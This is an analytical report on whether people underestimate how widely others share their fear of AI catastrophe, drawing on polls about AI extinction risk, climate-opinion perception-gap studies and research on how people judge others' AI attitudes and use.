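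A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. The result is easy to misread, because an answer of "too fast" could express a fear of catastrophe or a different worry, such as losing a job. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody, and said he didn't know where things would end up. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, worried that AI would make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but its speed didn't bother her.

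Headlines can describe a poll as being about catastrophe when its question wasn't. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent "serious harm to society". The Straits Times reported this in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, under a headline about preventing disaster. Serious harm could mean mass unemployment or a wave of fraud. The figure happens to match the 73% who were concerned about human survival, so the two are easy to confuse.

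Polls differ even on whether most Americans think AI is bad for society. In the ABC poll, 57% said it was bad and 42% said it was good. Three weeks earlier, in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% said a positive one, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, found that 42% expected a negative effect on the country over ten years, 17% a positive one, and 32% an equal mixture. Critics of AI outnumber its supporters in all three polls, but they are a majority only in the ABC poll, where nearly everyone answered either good or bad.

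Support for slowing AI down is also a weak measure of fear, because people might want a pause to protect their jobs or because they are satisfied with the AI they have. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted it to continue.

### Worry about losing control

Fear that AI will escape human control is more specific than general unease about AI, and it overlaps with fear of extinction. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to harm others.

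The Quinnipiac University Poll asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans using AI was the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous AI for 33%. People who were worried about both had to pick one, so the 33% understates how many fear autonomous AI. Still, among the 73% who are concerned about human survival, some may be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, and others of a system that nobody can switch off. A worker who fears an AI takeover therefore can't assume that 73% of people share that fear.

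*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) puts worry about loss of control at around 60% in various earlier polls and describes it as steady. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. That higher figure measures what people want from the government, and people can want this without worrying about loss of control.

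### Worry that people raise themselves

All the figures so far come from polls that named the danger, which respondents may not think about otherwise. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain, without prompting them, to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI or robots. Far more would mention climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and asteroids or other cosmic events (25%). The Existential Risk Observatory had asked a similar open question in the United States and the Netherlands, and about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

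More than 9% of Britons may worry about AI, because people could name only three causes, and someone who thought AI the fourth most likely would have left it out. AI came fifth in YouGov's American survey, and 46% were still concerned about it.

In 2023, YouGov showed Britons a list of possible causes of extinction and let them choose up to three. About 17% chose AI. Rethink Priorities' respondents, who were not shown a list, gave more answers each, which should have raised every figure. Climate change did rise, from 38% to 58%, but AI's share fell by almost half. Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of extinction by AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, unless they see from a list that it is an acceptable answer.

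If the second explanation is right, people held back from naming AI even on an online form, with no colleagues watching. That seems less likely than forgetting, but the survey can't rule it out. Researchers could test it by first telling a random half of respondents that other people had given unusual answers. If more of that half than of the other half named AI, embarrassment would be part of the reason people leave it out.

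Few people treat AI as a priority, either. In the poll that Jain reported, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. By subtraction, AI was a top issue for roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely and 5% of everyone else. The figures are so rounded that there may be no difference. Thinking extinction likely seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter named AI as a top issue.

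Jain's title concludes that these voters don't care. They might instead think that nothing can be done, or save their two choices for problems they expect politicians to solve. Some may have said "likely" without giving it much thought, much as a quarter of YouGov's respondents expressed concern about aliens.

Results were similar a year earlier, in June 2025, when Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

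In October 2025 they also tested which worries about AI would get Americans to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them in sets of four to 1,063 people, who picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

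This method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if every message would have persuaded every respondent. Three messages are also few for judging a whole theme, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health. The test doesn't measure how many people fear extinction, but it does suggest that extinction was a poor subject for rousing the public in late 2025.

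Unprompted worry matters for measuring pluralistic ignorance because it is closer to what people hear from one another. If a pollster asks an office worker how many people "worry about AI", she may count only those who bring it up themselves. Her guess will then look far too low next to the 73% who say they are concerned when asked, even though she only understood the question differently.

### Which majority claims hold

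The table sets the main wordings beside the shares they produced. All rows are for the United States except the British one.

| What people said | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | March 2026 | 80% | Texas Scorecard |
| AI is developing too fast | October 2026 | 64% | Los Angeles Times |
| More concerned about autonomous AI agents than about human misuse | September 2026 | 33% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
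| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Very concerned about the same | September 2026 | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| A significant risk or near certainty of the same | September 2026 | 37% | The Express Tribune |
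| A high risk of human extinction | October 2026 | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Extinction because of AI is likely (registered voters) | May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| AI named, unprompted, among three likeliest causes of extinction (Britain) | July–August 2024 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI is one of my two top issues (registered voters) | May–June 2026 | 6% | Jain |

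Most Americans are concerned about AI in general. In September 2026, one pollster found that most were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and another, using a different sample, found that most saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. Both results are too far above 50% for sampling error to explain. Most Americans also worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, though that harm could fall well short of a catastrophe.

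None of these polls supports the claim that most Americans are very worried about extinction or think it likely. Few people mentioned it unprompted, so it is doubtful that most would raise the subject themselves. The British and Dutch evidence covers only what people named as the most likely causes of extinction, so most people there could be worried about AI without it showing up in these surveys.

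## Climate surveys that found people underestimate shared concern

The idea that people underestimate each other's fear of AI draws on research on climate change. In many countries, most people tell pollsters that they care about climate change but guess that most others in their country don't. The most detailed evidence comes from the United States.

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, surveyed 6,119 US adults in April and May 2021. They asked respondents to estimate the percentage of Americans who felt at least "somewhat" worried about climate change, and the percentage who supported each of four policies. Respondents could enter any number. Sparkman and colleagues took the true figures from polls that the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication had conducted the same year through the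 same survey company.

| | Actual share | Average estimate | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried | 66% | 43% | −23 points |
| Support solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% | −37 points |
| Support a carbon tax, with other taxes cut by the same amount | 67% | 37% | −30 points |
| Support a Green New Deal (described as a jobs and clean energy programme) | 66% | 38% | −28 points |

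The fourth policy, a requirement that all electricity come from renewable sources by 2035, had 66% support. The average estimate of that support was about 40% or about 43%. It is unclear which, because the published average and its confidence interval don't match.

Supporters of these policies outnumbered everyone else by about two to one, but Americans believed nearly the reverse. Sparkman and colleagues call this a false social reality, meaning that almost everyone in a society mistakes the majority view for a minority view.

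On each question, between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low, but this includes everyone who had no idea and answered 50%. The averages are better evidence, because a public that was just guessing 50% would not average 37%. Answers clustered around 50% and 25%. A preference for round numbers can't explain the cluster at 25%, since 75% is just as round and was much closer to the truth. But Sparkman and colleagues didn't ask how sure people were of their answers, so they can't show that respondents were confident in their mistake, which is one of the conditions for pluralistic ignorance.

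### Who erred most

People who called themselves very conservative underestimated support for the policies by 33 points on average, and very liberal people by 22. This difference reflects the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views, since conservatives are less likely to support the policies themselves. But the effect doesn't explain why both groups underestimated support, because false consensus alone would have led very liberal people to guess too high.

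Black respondents were off by 35 points and White respondents by 25. Education made almost no difference. People who had left school without a diploma were off by 28 points, and people with doctorates by 27. Living among people who cared about the climate helped only slightly, since the error was about 28 points in the states that voted most heavily for Donald Trump in 2020 and about 26 in those that voted most heavily for Joe Biden. People were no better at judging opinion in their own state than in the whole country.

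Regular viewers of Fox News and other conservative outlets made less accurate estimates than non-viewers, and so did people who followed small left-wing outlets such as *The Nation*. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that these left-wing readers know their news source is unusual and assume their opinions are too. These are correlations, and people choose their news partly because of what they already believe.

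Sparkman and colleagues didn't ask respondents whether they were worried themselves, so the survey can't show how common worried people think worry is, which matters most for self-silencing. Party affiliation is a rough substitute for that missing question. Most Democrats worry about climate change, and their average estimate was below 50% on every question, so many worried people probably thought they were in a minority.

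One possible reason is that people's picture of public opinion is out of date. Psychologists have found that perceptions can trail real changes in opinion by decades, especially when laws haven't changed to reflect them. *To create serious movement on climate change, we must dispel the myth* (Frantz, 2022), a commentary on the study, reports that concern about the climate had risen dramatically in the previous three years, to 78% of Americans. Respondents who guessed 43% may have been thinking of the earlier, lower level of concern.

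### Other countries and people who should know better

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Global Climate Change Survey asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. According to Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*, 69% said they would. The interviewers then asked how many out of 100 other respondents in the same country would be willing, and the average guess was 43. Each country's average guess was too low.

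The error varied considerably by country. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, report an average gap of 28.7 points across countries, with about 12 in Thailand, 13 in France, 28 in Germany and 44 in Guinea. Organised climate denial or American party politics might explain a gap in the United States, but neither is a good explanation for the one in Guinea.

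People who expected more of their compatriots to contribute were more willing to contribute themselves. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess went with a 0.46-point higher chance of being willing. If the guess causes the willingness, correcting a 26-point error could persuade another 12% or so of the world's population (0.46 × 26). But people may be guessing others' views from their own, in which case correcting their guesses wouldn't make them more willing. Powdthavee and Geiger describe the guesses as people's own views projected onto others, with a downward shift. The survey data can't show which explanation is right, because interviewers asked both questions at the same time.

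People who pay attention to public opinion also make this error. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) reports six surveys of ordinary citizens, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China. All of these groups underestimated how common pro-climate positions were, and their guesses about other people's views leaned toward their own. Sparkman and colleagues also mention a survey of US congressional staff, many of whom underestimated support for limits on carbon pollution in their own district. One possible reason is that staff hear more from lobbyists and angry callers than from typical voters.

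*Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) cites research in which climate scientists underestimated how concerned other experts were. This suggests that specialists can misjudge each other's worries even when they read each other's papers, which may also be true of AI researchers.

### Concern for people not yet born

A US study of concern for future generations is closer to the subject of AI catastrophe, since human extinction would prevent those generations from existing. For *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos recruited two online samples of about 500 people each, with quotas to match the US population. People in one sample gave their own views, and people in the other guessed the average American's.

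For the main measure, people sorted the present generation and the next 50 into circles of moral concern, from an inner circle to a region outside the moral boundary. A generation meant everyone born within a 25-year period. Law and colleagues recorded the point where each person's concern fell to zero and stayed there. They also asked how many generations people should consider when making collective decisions, and how many generations elected officials should consider when making laws.

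| | Average of people's own answers | Average guess about other Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Generations until moral concern ends | 28 | 21 |
| Generations to consider in collective decisions | 17 | 13 |
| Generations to consider in making laws | 16 | 13 |

Americans underestimated each other on all three measures. The differences were modest compared with how much people disagreed among themselves, and they were measured in numbers of generations, not in the share of people who care. They don't show that a concerned majority believes it is a minority.

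An average can also mislead when opinions are so spread out. Suppose seven people out of ten say 8 generations and three say 38. The average is 17, although most people said 8. Someone who guessed 13 for a typical member of the group would count as underestimating its concern, even though her guess was higher than most members' answers. Law and colleagues' data may have a similar shape. On the question about collective decisions, the standard deviation was as large as the average, which on a scale from 0 to 50 usually means that a minority gave very high numbers.

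Law and colleagues argue that because people think others care less than they do, they are unlikely to be feigning concern to fit in. But people could still exaggerate to seem more farsighted than their neighbors, in which case they would overstate their own concern and understate everyone else's.

Law and colleagues include limits on dangerous AI among the policies that people might feel freer to support if they knew how many others shared their concern. But they didn't ask anyone about AI, and a person can care about the year 2700 while thinking that AI poses no threat to it.

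### Whether people who misjudge others talk less

None of these surveys measured whether people kept quiet about climate change. When Geiger and Swim were writing, about a quarter of Americans said they regularly discussed it, far fewer than said it concerned them. Geiger and Swim suspected that people kept quiet because they thought others didn't share their concern, which is the mechanism that would matter for AI.

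In pilot surveys of psychology students at Pennsylvania State University, only 30% of 89 students correctly said that most other students were concerned about climate change. The rest mostly believed that students were disengaged, doubtful or polarised.

How wrong those students were depends on what counts as concerned. A standard questionnaire classed 7% of 365 students as "alarmed", 40% as "concerned" and another 40% as "cautious", so there is a concerned majority only if the cautious students are included. A student could reasonably think that fewer than half of her peers were really concerned, but not that most of them doubted climate change, since only about one in ten did. The majorities in the AI polls also depend on including people who are only "somewhat" concerned.

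For their first main study, Geiger and Swim chose 305 students who did not doubt climate change themselves. At the start of term, some had said that most students were concerned, and the rest had held one of the three common misperceptions. About six weeks later, the students imagined working on a group project with four classmates when the conversation turned to the weather. Those who had judged their peers correctly were more willing to bring up climate change.

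Geiger and Swim also asked how the students expected to come across, to test two possible reasons for reluctance to speak, fear of being disliked and fear of looking incompetent. Only the fear of looking incompetent helped to explain the results. The same may be true of AI, which is also a technical subject where a listener can ask questions the speaker can't answer. That would fit Katja Grace's suggestion that people speak more easily when they have evidence to cite, since citing evidence helps a speaker look competent but does little to make her likeable.

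The study is correlational, however, and at least two other explanations fit its result. Talking about climate change may correct students' misperception by showing them that their peers are concerned. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*, Sandra Geiger, who has tested public-consensus messages in 11 countries, says that silence can make others seem not to care. Or a third factor may lead students both to talk about climate change and to think that concern is common. For example, a student with environmentalist friends would have good reason to think so and plenty of practice discussing the subject.

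Measuring students' perceptions six weeks before their willingness to talk doesn't show that one affected the other, because someone who was talkative in October was probably talkative in September too. Students also reported only what they would do in an imaginary library, and nobody observed them with real classmates.

Geiger and Swim therefore also ran an experiment, varying what people were told about their peers' opinions. Concerned participants were more willing to discuss climate change after learning that others shared their concern than after a message that reinforced the usual misperception. Because the researchers controlled the messages, the difference can't come from talkative people having better-informed friends, so it is evidence that beliefs about others' opinions affect willingness to speak.

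But it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the correction. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* that Geiger and Swim misinformed some of their participants. To use invented figures, if 60% of people were willing to speak after an accurate message and 40% after a false one, the accurate message might have raised the figure from 40%, or it might have had no effect while the false one lowered the figure from 60%. Only the first explanation would suggest that publishing a poll could get people talking.

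The comparison with AI also depends on whose opinions people have in mind. Geiger and Swim expected that beliefs about fellow students would predict willingness to talk but beliefs about the American public would not, because the public is a more distant group. Slee made a similar point about strangers in a distant city.

### Hedging toward 50%

People misjudge percentages on many subjects that have nothing to do with pluralistic ignorance. They greatly overestimate the share of their compatriots who are immigrants or Muslims, and underestimate the share who are Christian. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, trace the overestimates to general features of how people think about quantities. If the same features shape guesses about climate opinion, part of the perception gap is not specific to climate.

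YouGov explains that someone who has met hardly any Jewish people may suspect that her experience is unrepresentative, so she raises her guess about their number toward the size of a typical group. Someone who has met almost nobody but Christians lowers her guess about Christians for the same reason. This is sensible when people are unsure, and it makes their guesses more accurate on the whole, but they predictably overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones.

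The usual model works with log-odds instead of percentages. If a share *p* of people hold a view, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The model is:

log-odds of the estimate = *k* × log-odds of the true share + (1 − *k*) × log-odds of the prior guess

The prior guess is what a person with no other information would say about a typical group. The weight *k* runs from 0, for someone who relies only on that guess, to 1, for someone who relies only on what she knows about the specific group.

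If 73% of people hold a view, the prior guess is 50% and *k* is one half, then under the model people would estimate the share at about 62%. The odds for 73% are 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and the log-odds are 0.99. Because a prior guess of 50% has log-odds of zero, the model halves the 0.99 to about 0.50, which converts back to 62%. By the same calculation, people would estimate a true 46% at about 48% and a true 9% at about 24%.

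People in this example underestimate the 73% by 11 points and overestimate the 9% by 15 purely because they hedge their guesses, not because they have heard anything false. A researcher who asked only about the large majority could easily conclude that the public showed pluralistic ignorance.

The model does well on ordinary demographic questions. In a 2014 Ipsos poll, people in 14 countries guessed the sizes of various groups in their own population. They overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases. Allowing for hedging cut the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6.

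The model fits the climate surveys less well. With a prior guess of 50% and a *k* of one half, it predicts that Americans would estimate the share who worry about climate change, which is actually 66%, at about 58%, but they estimated 43%. It predicts an estimate of about 67% for the 80% who support renewable energy on public land, but they again estimated 43%.

If the prior guess is 50%, no value of *k* lets the model explain why people mistake a majority for a minority. People who ignored all their evidence would answer exactly 50%, and giving any weight to accurate evidence of a majority would raise their answer. Hedging toward 50% can only make them think a large majority is a smaller one.

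Hedging could therefore explain at most the distance between the true figure and 50%, which is 16 of the 23 points for worry and 17 of the 30 for the carbon tax. At least 7 and 13 points, respectively, need another cause. Hedging would reach that maximum only in the extreme case where people know nothing about public opinion on the climate.

The other cause could be a lower prior guess. If *k* is one half, people would need a prior guess between 13% and 23% to produce the estimates in Sparkman and colleagues' survey. They might guess that low if they assume that causes demanding big changes usually have minority support. But researchers can't observe a prior guess directly, and if they can choose any prior, the model can fit almost any average. For a fair test, they could ask the same people about many opinions whose true popularity is known, estimate the prior from those answers, and then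 check whether the climate estimates are still too low.

Alternatively, the evidence people start from may be misleading. They may remember public opinion from an earlier decade, see too many climate sceptics on television, or seldom hear worried people voice their concern. In each case they would be mistaken about climate opinion in particular, which is what researchers usually mean by pluralistic ignorance.

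Simple hedging doesn't easily explain the results of the future-generations study either. The scale ran from 0 to 50, so unsure people might shift their guesses toward 25. That would push guesses above the true average of 17, but people guessed 13. Where the true average was 28, shifting toward 25 could not have produced their guess of 21. If people had a prior guess, it must again have been low.

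### Whether people exaggerate their concern to pollsters

A different objection is that people's guesses are about right and the polls overstate concern and policy support. Respondents may say they worry about the climate because it sounds responsible, or agree to a policy because its description is appealing. The Green New Deal question, for instance, described the plan as bringing jobs, a stronger economy and clean energy, with no mention of a cost.

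*Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* presents evidence from list experiments in Germany and the United States that some people hide their skepticism when asked directly. In a list experiment, researchers give half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement. If the average count is 2.0 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it. If that figure is higher than the share who agree when asked directly, some people were probably hiding their view.

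Sparkman and colleagues reply that they described the four policies to respondents in the same words that the Yale pollsters had used. If flattering wording inflates support, they argue, it should inflate people's estimates of support as well. (The question about worry did differ, since the pollsters had asked about "global warming". Another poll from the same period that asked about "climate change" found more concern, at 72%, so matching the wording would probably have widened the gap.)

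The reply works against the objection that a description makes a policy sound better than it is, because respondents read the same description, but it is weaker against the objection that people exaggerate to look good. Sparkman and colleagues asked what percentage of Americans held each opinion, not what percentage would tell a pollster that they did. Someone who thinks that 45% of Americans truly support a carbon tax, and that another 22% would falsely claim to, should answer 45%. If she is right about both groups, a poll would find 67% support, and her answer would appear to be 22 points too low.

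But exaggeration would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. For the estimate of 43% to be correct, about a third of the people who told pollsters they were worried would have to be unconcerned in private. For renewable energy on public land, nearly half of the supporters would have to be pretending. The global survey's researchers checked their question in the United States by giving people money to divide. People who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more to a climate charity than people who said they wouldn't. The answers evidently reflected some willingness to give, though donating money that researchers have just handed over is easier than making a monthly payment.

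In the climate surveys, hedging and exaggeration probably both make the gap look larger than it is. Even after allowing for both, people probably do underestimate shared concern, at least in the United States. No single survey has measured all the quantities needed to estimate by how much.

### What the explanations predict for AI

The AI polls suit a comparison because different questions about much the same fear have produced both majorities and small minorities. The table applies the model to four of these polls, with *k* set to one half. One column uses a prior guess of 50%, and the other uses 20%, which is in the range that would fit the American climate estimates.

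| Answer to a poll about AI | Actual share | Estimate if people hedge toward 50% | Estimate if people hedge toward 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival (US, 2026) | 73% | 62% | 45% |
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (US, 2023) | 46% | 48% | 32% |
| High risk of human extinction (US, 2026) | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| AI named, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction (Britain, 2024) | 9% | 24% | 14% |

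If people only hedge their guesses toward 50%, they should underestimate the 73% but overestimate the 33% and the 9%. An average guess of 62% for the first question would therefore be weak evidence that worried people feel alone, because people who knew the true figure but doubted their own knowledge would guess the same. An average guess of 45% would be much stronger evidence, as would a guess below 33% for the share who see a high risk of extinction.

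The lower prior guess was chosen to fit climate opinion, and AI may differ. If people assume that any alarming cause has few supporters, they should underestimate worry about AI to a similar degree. But they might overestimate it if they misjudged concern about the climate because sceptics were prominent in the news. In September 2026, prominent people in the AI industry were publicly warning about AI, and someone who followed the coverage could conclude that everyone was frightened.

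If people underestimate others' worry because their impressions are out of date, the gap between guesses and actual worry would change over time. People who formed their idea of public opinion in 2023, when fear of AI was probably less common, would guess too low in 2026 and improve later if opinion settled. Repeatedly asking people how worried they are and how worried they think others are would show whether guesses lag behind actual worry.

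People have a reason to overstate their worry about the climate, because that worry is respectable in much of society. They may understate a worry that AI will kill everyone, because it may still sound eccentric. Rethink Priorities gave fear of looking silly as one of two explanations for why so few Britons named AI unprompted. If that explanation is right, polls may understate worry about AI, and the true perception gap would be larger than the measured one. A list experiment on fear of AI could check this.

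If underestimating shared concern silences people, then those who worry about AI in particular should guess too low, including about the groups they talk to, since those are the people whose reactions they have to face.

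## Surveys on what people think others feel about AI

No published survey seems to have asked the public both whether they fear AI catastrophe and how many others they think do. Searches of the web, news and preprints in October 2026 turned up none, but they weren't exhaustive. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies of opinion on AI between 2014 and 2023, and one of those questions could be about how many other people fear AI catastrophe.

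Researchers have asked people how they think others feel about AI in general, and how many others they think use it. The study closest to this report's question suggests that people overestimate others' worry.

### Whether other people like AI

Few studies have examined whether people underestimate others' attitudes toward AI. The main one, *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI*, appeared in the Journal of Applied Social Psychology in June 2026. It reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others' attitudes toward AI were. This error reduced their own intentions to use AI, with medium-sized effects.

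If liking AI were the opposite of fearing it, people who underestimate how much others like it would overestimate how much others fear it. A worried office worker would then think more people shared her fear than actually do, so underestimating others' fear could not explain her silence.

How risky people thought AI was explained part of the effect on their intentions. The risks of using an AI tool are presumably things like errors and lost privacy, not extinction. But if beliefs about others can change how risky a technology seems, someone who wrongly thinks nobody else fears AI may come to fear it less. That would resemble Latané and Darley's explanation of their smoke experiment, in which other people's calm made the smoke seem harmless.

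People may expect others to dislike AI because they think others get less out of it. *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT. Respondents tended to think they would benefit from it more than others and could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently. This gap in perceived skill depended on how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not on how much they actually knew. People who saw a wide gap were less supportive of government regulation and more supportive of teaching others to use the tool. But someone can think her neighbors are bad at using ChatGPT, or get little from it, without thinking they dislike it.

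Managers seem to make the opposite error. *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong* (Lovich, Meier and Taylor, 2025) found that 76% of executives believed employees were enthusiastic about AI. Only 31% of employees who don't manage anyone agreed, and many of them feared for their jobs.

The 76% is the share of executives who held a belief, not their average estimate, so the 45-point difference isn't a perception gap. If 31% of employees are enthusiastic and every executive guesses 51%, all of the executives could say that most employees are enthusiastic, although their guesses are only 20 points too high. EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers’ AI trust and use* similarly compares the 79% of AI experts who think consumers use AI several times a day with the 27% of consumers who do.

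Executives are also judging a group they don't belong to, so their mistake isn't pluralistic ignorance. The mistake could still keep employees quiet, since few people volunteer their fears about a technology their boss assumes excites them.

### How many other people use AI

Studies also disagree about whether people overestimate or underestimate others' use of AI, even though use should be easier to judge than feelings. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) conclude that people overestimate others' use of AI to write or alter messages. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) conclude that people underestimate it. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of students at Middlebury College in the United States, reports that students slightly overestimated others' use of AI for schoolwork.

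| Who answered | What they judged about others | Average answer | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 UK adults (Purcell and colleagues) | How likely others were to use AI that alters text, voice or video (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 2.8 for their own likelihood |
| 765 US adults (Purcell and colleagues) | The same (0 to 100) | 71 | 40 for their own likelihood |
| 647 US adults (Zhu and Molnar) | Share of Americans who had ever used AI to write or edit messages | 42% | 46% of participants had done so in the past two weeks |
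| Middlebury students (*Generative AI in Higher Education*) | Share of peers who regularly used AI for schoolwork | 65% | 62% used it at least occasionally |

Purcell and colleagues compared people's expectations of others' use of the tools with their expectations of their own, but didn't measure actual use. These expectations may differ for reasons other than error. A person may rate others as very likely to use a tool because she is sure somebody will, even if she thinks most people won't. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, notes that the researchers left "others" undefined and collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before many current tools were widely used.

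In the American study, though, each participant answered either about themselves or about others, so the large difference between the two can't come from people deliberately contrasting themselves with others on the same form. People also expected their own behavior to follow their sense of what was acceptable more closely than other people's behavior would. Each extra point of acceptability went with 0.78 points of expected use for oneself, but only 0.34 for others. Americans similarly thought that others cared less than they did about future generations. If people see fear of AI catastrophe as a mark of responsibility, they may likewise underestimate how many others share it.

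Zhu and Molnar may be wrong about the direction of the error. They compared guesses about the whole country with the habits of paid online survey takers, who probably use AI more than most people. They also cite a nationally representative survey from August 2024, which found that about 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for any purpose. The share using it for messages must have been lower, so a guess of 42% was probably too high, unless many people had tried it for messages and stopped.

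Their participants guessed even lower, 34%, for friends, relatives and other people close to them. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people want to think well of those they know, and would be disappointed to learn that a friend's kind message came from a chatbot. A similar difference in guesses about fear of AI could matter more than the national figure, because a person who thinks that many strangers share her worry but her friends don't has little reason to mention it to them.

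In a follow-up experiment described in PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely than others to suspect that a message they received was AI-written. They knew from their own behavior that people can use AI without anyone noticing, but they didn't apply this to the sender. Someone who hides her fear of AI could make the same mistake by taking her colleagues' silence as a sign that they are unafraid.

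The Middlebury students were the most accurate, with an average guess within 4 points of the truth. They had plenty of chances to see each other use AI, whereas people can't tell that others are afraid unless they say so. But the size of the error depends on what counts as use. More than 80% of students had used AI for academic purposes by the December 2024 survey, and by that measure a guess of 65% is about 15 points too low.

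It also depends on whom students had in mind. AI use ranged from 53% to 81% across groups of students, such as those in different fields, but the groups' average guesses ranged only from 64% to 69%. If students were thinking of their own group, those in low-use groups guessed too high and those in the highest-use groups guessed too low.

In August 2025, researchers in Australia registered a study with a better way to elicit guesses. University students report their use of generative AI and whether they think using it is morally acceptable, then guess what percentage of others share a behavior or view. A few of the students whose guesses are closest to the true averages receive a bonus. In a second stage, the researchers plan to tell a random half of the participants how common AI use is, to see whether this changes their attitudes or what they would pay for AI tools. No results seem to have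 appeared yet.

### How people could underestimate both liking and fear

People can underestimate both how many others like AI and how many fear it, because many people do both. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37% of adults were equally excited and concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited.

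Suppose that out of 100 people, 70 like using AI tools and 70 fear AI could threaten human survival. At least 40 must do both, since the two groups add up to 140. But someone who imagines the public as two camps, one that likes AI and one that fears it, will make guesses that add up to 100. If she guesses 50 and 50, she underestimates each group by 20. She may see colleagues happily using a chatbot and conclude that they aren't worried about where the technology is going.

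*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup results in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Because this compares countries, the people within a country who use AI daily may not be the ones who are fearful.

People may also be thinking of different things when they hear "AI". Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* uses this to explain why two polls in 2025 seemed to conflict. Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, and Americans were almost evenly split on whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Pew asked about feelings, and concerned people outnumbered excited people by five to one. Someone guessing how others feel about "AI" might therefore have a writing assistant in mind, and their answer might not show how worried they think others are about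 extinction.

Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 AI concerns, ranging from job losses to plagiarism, and found that one general factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in their answers. People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the others. If people think of others' attitudes in the same way, someone who underestimates others' enthusiasm may overestimate all of their fears, including fear of catastrophe. But the general factor leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and people's guesses about others may not follow the pattern of their own worries.

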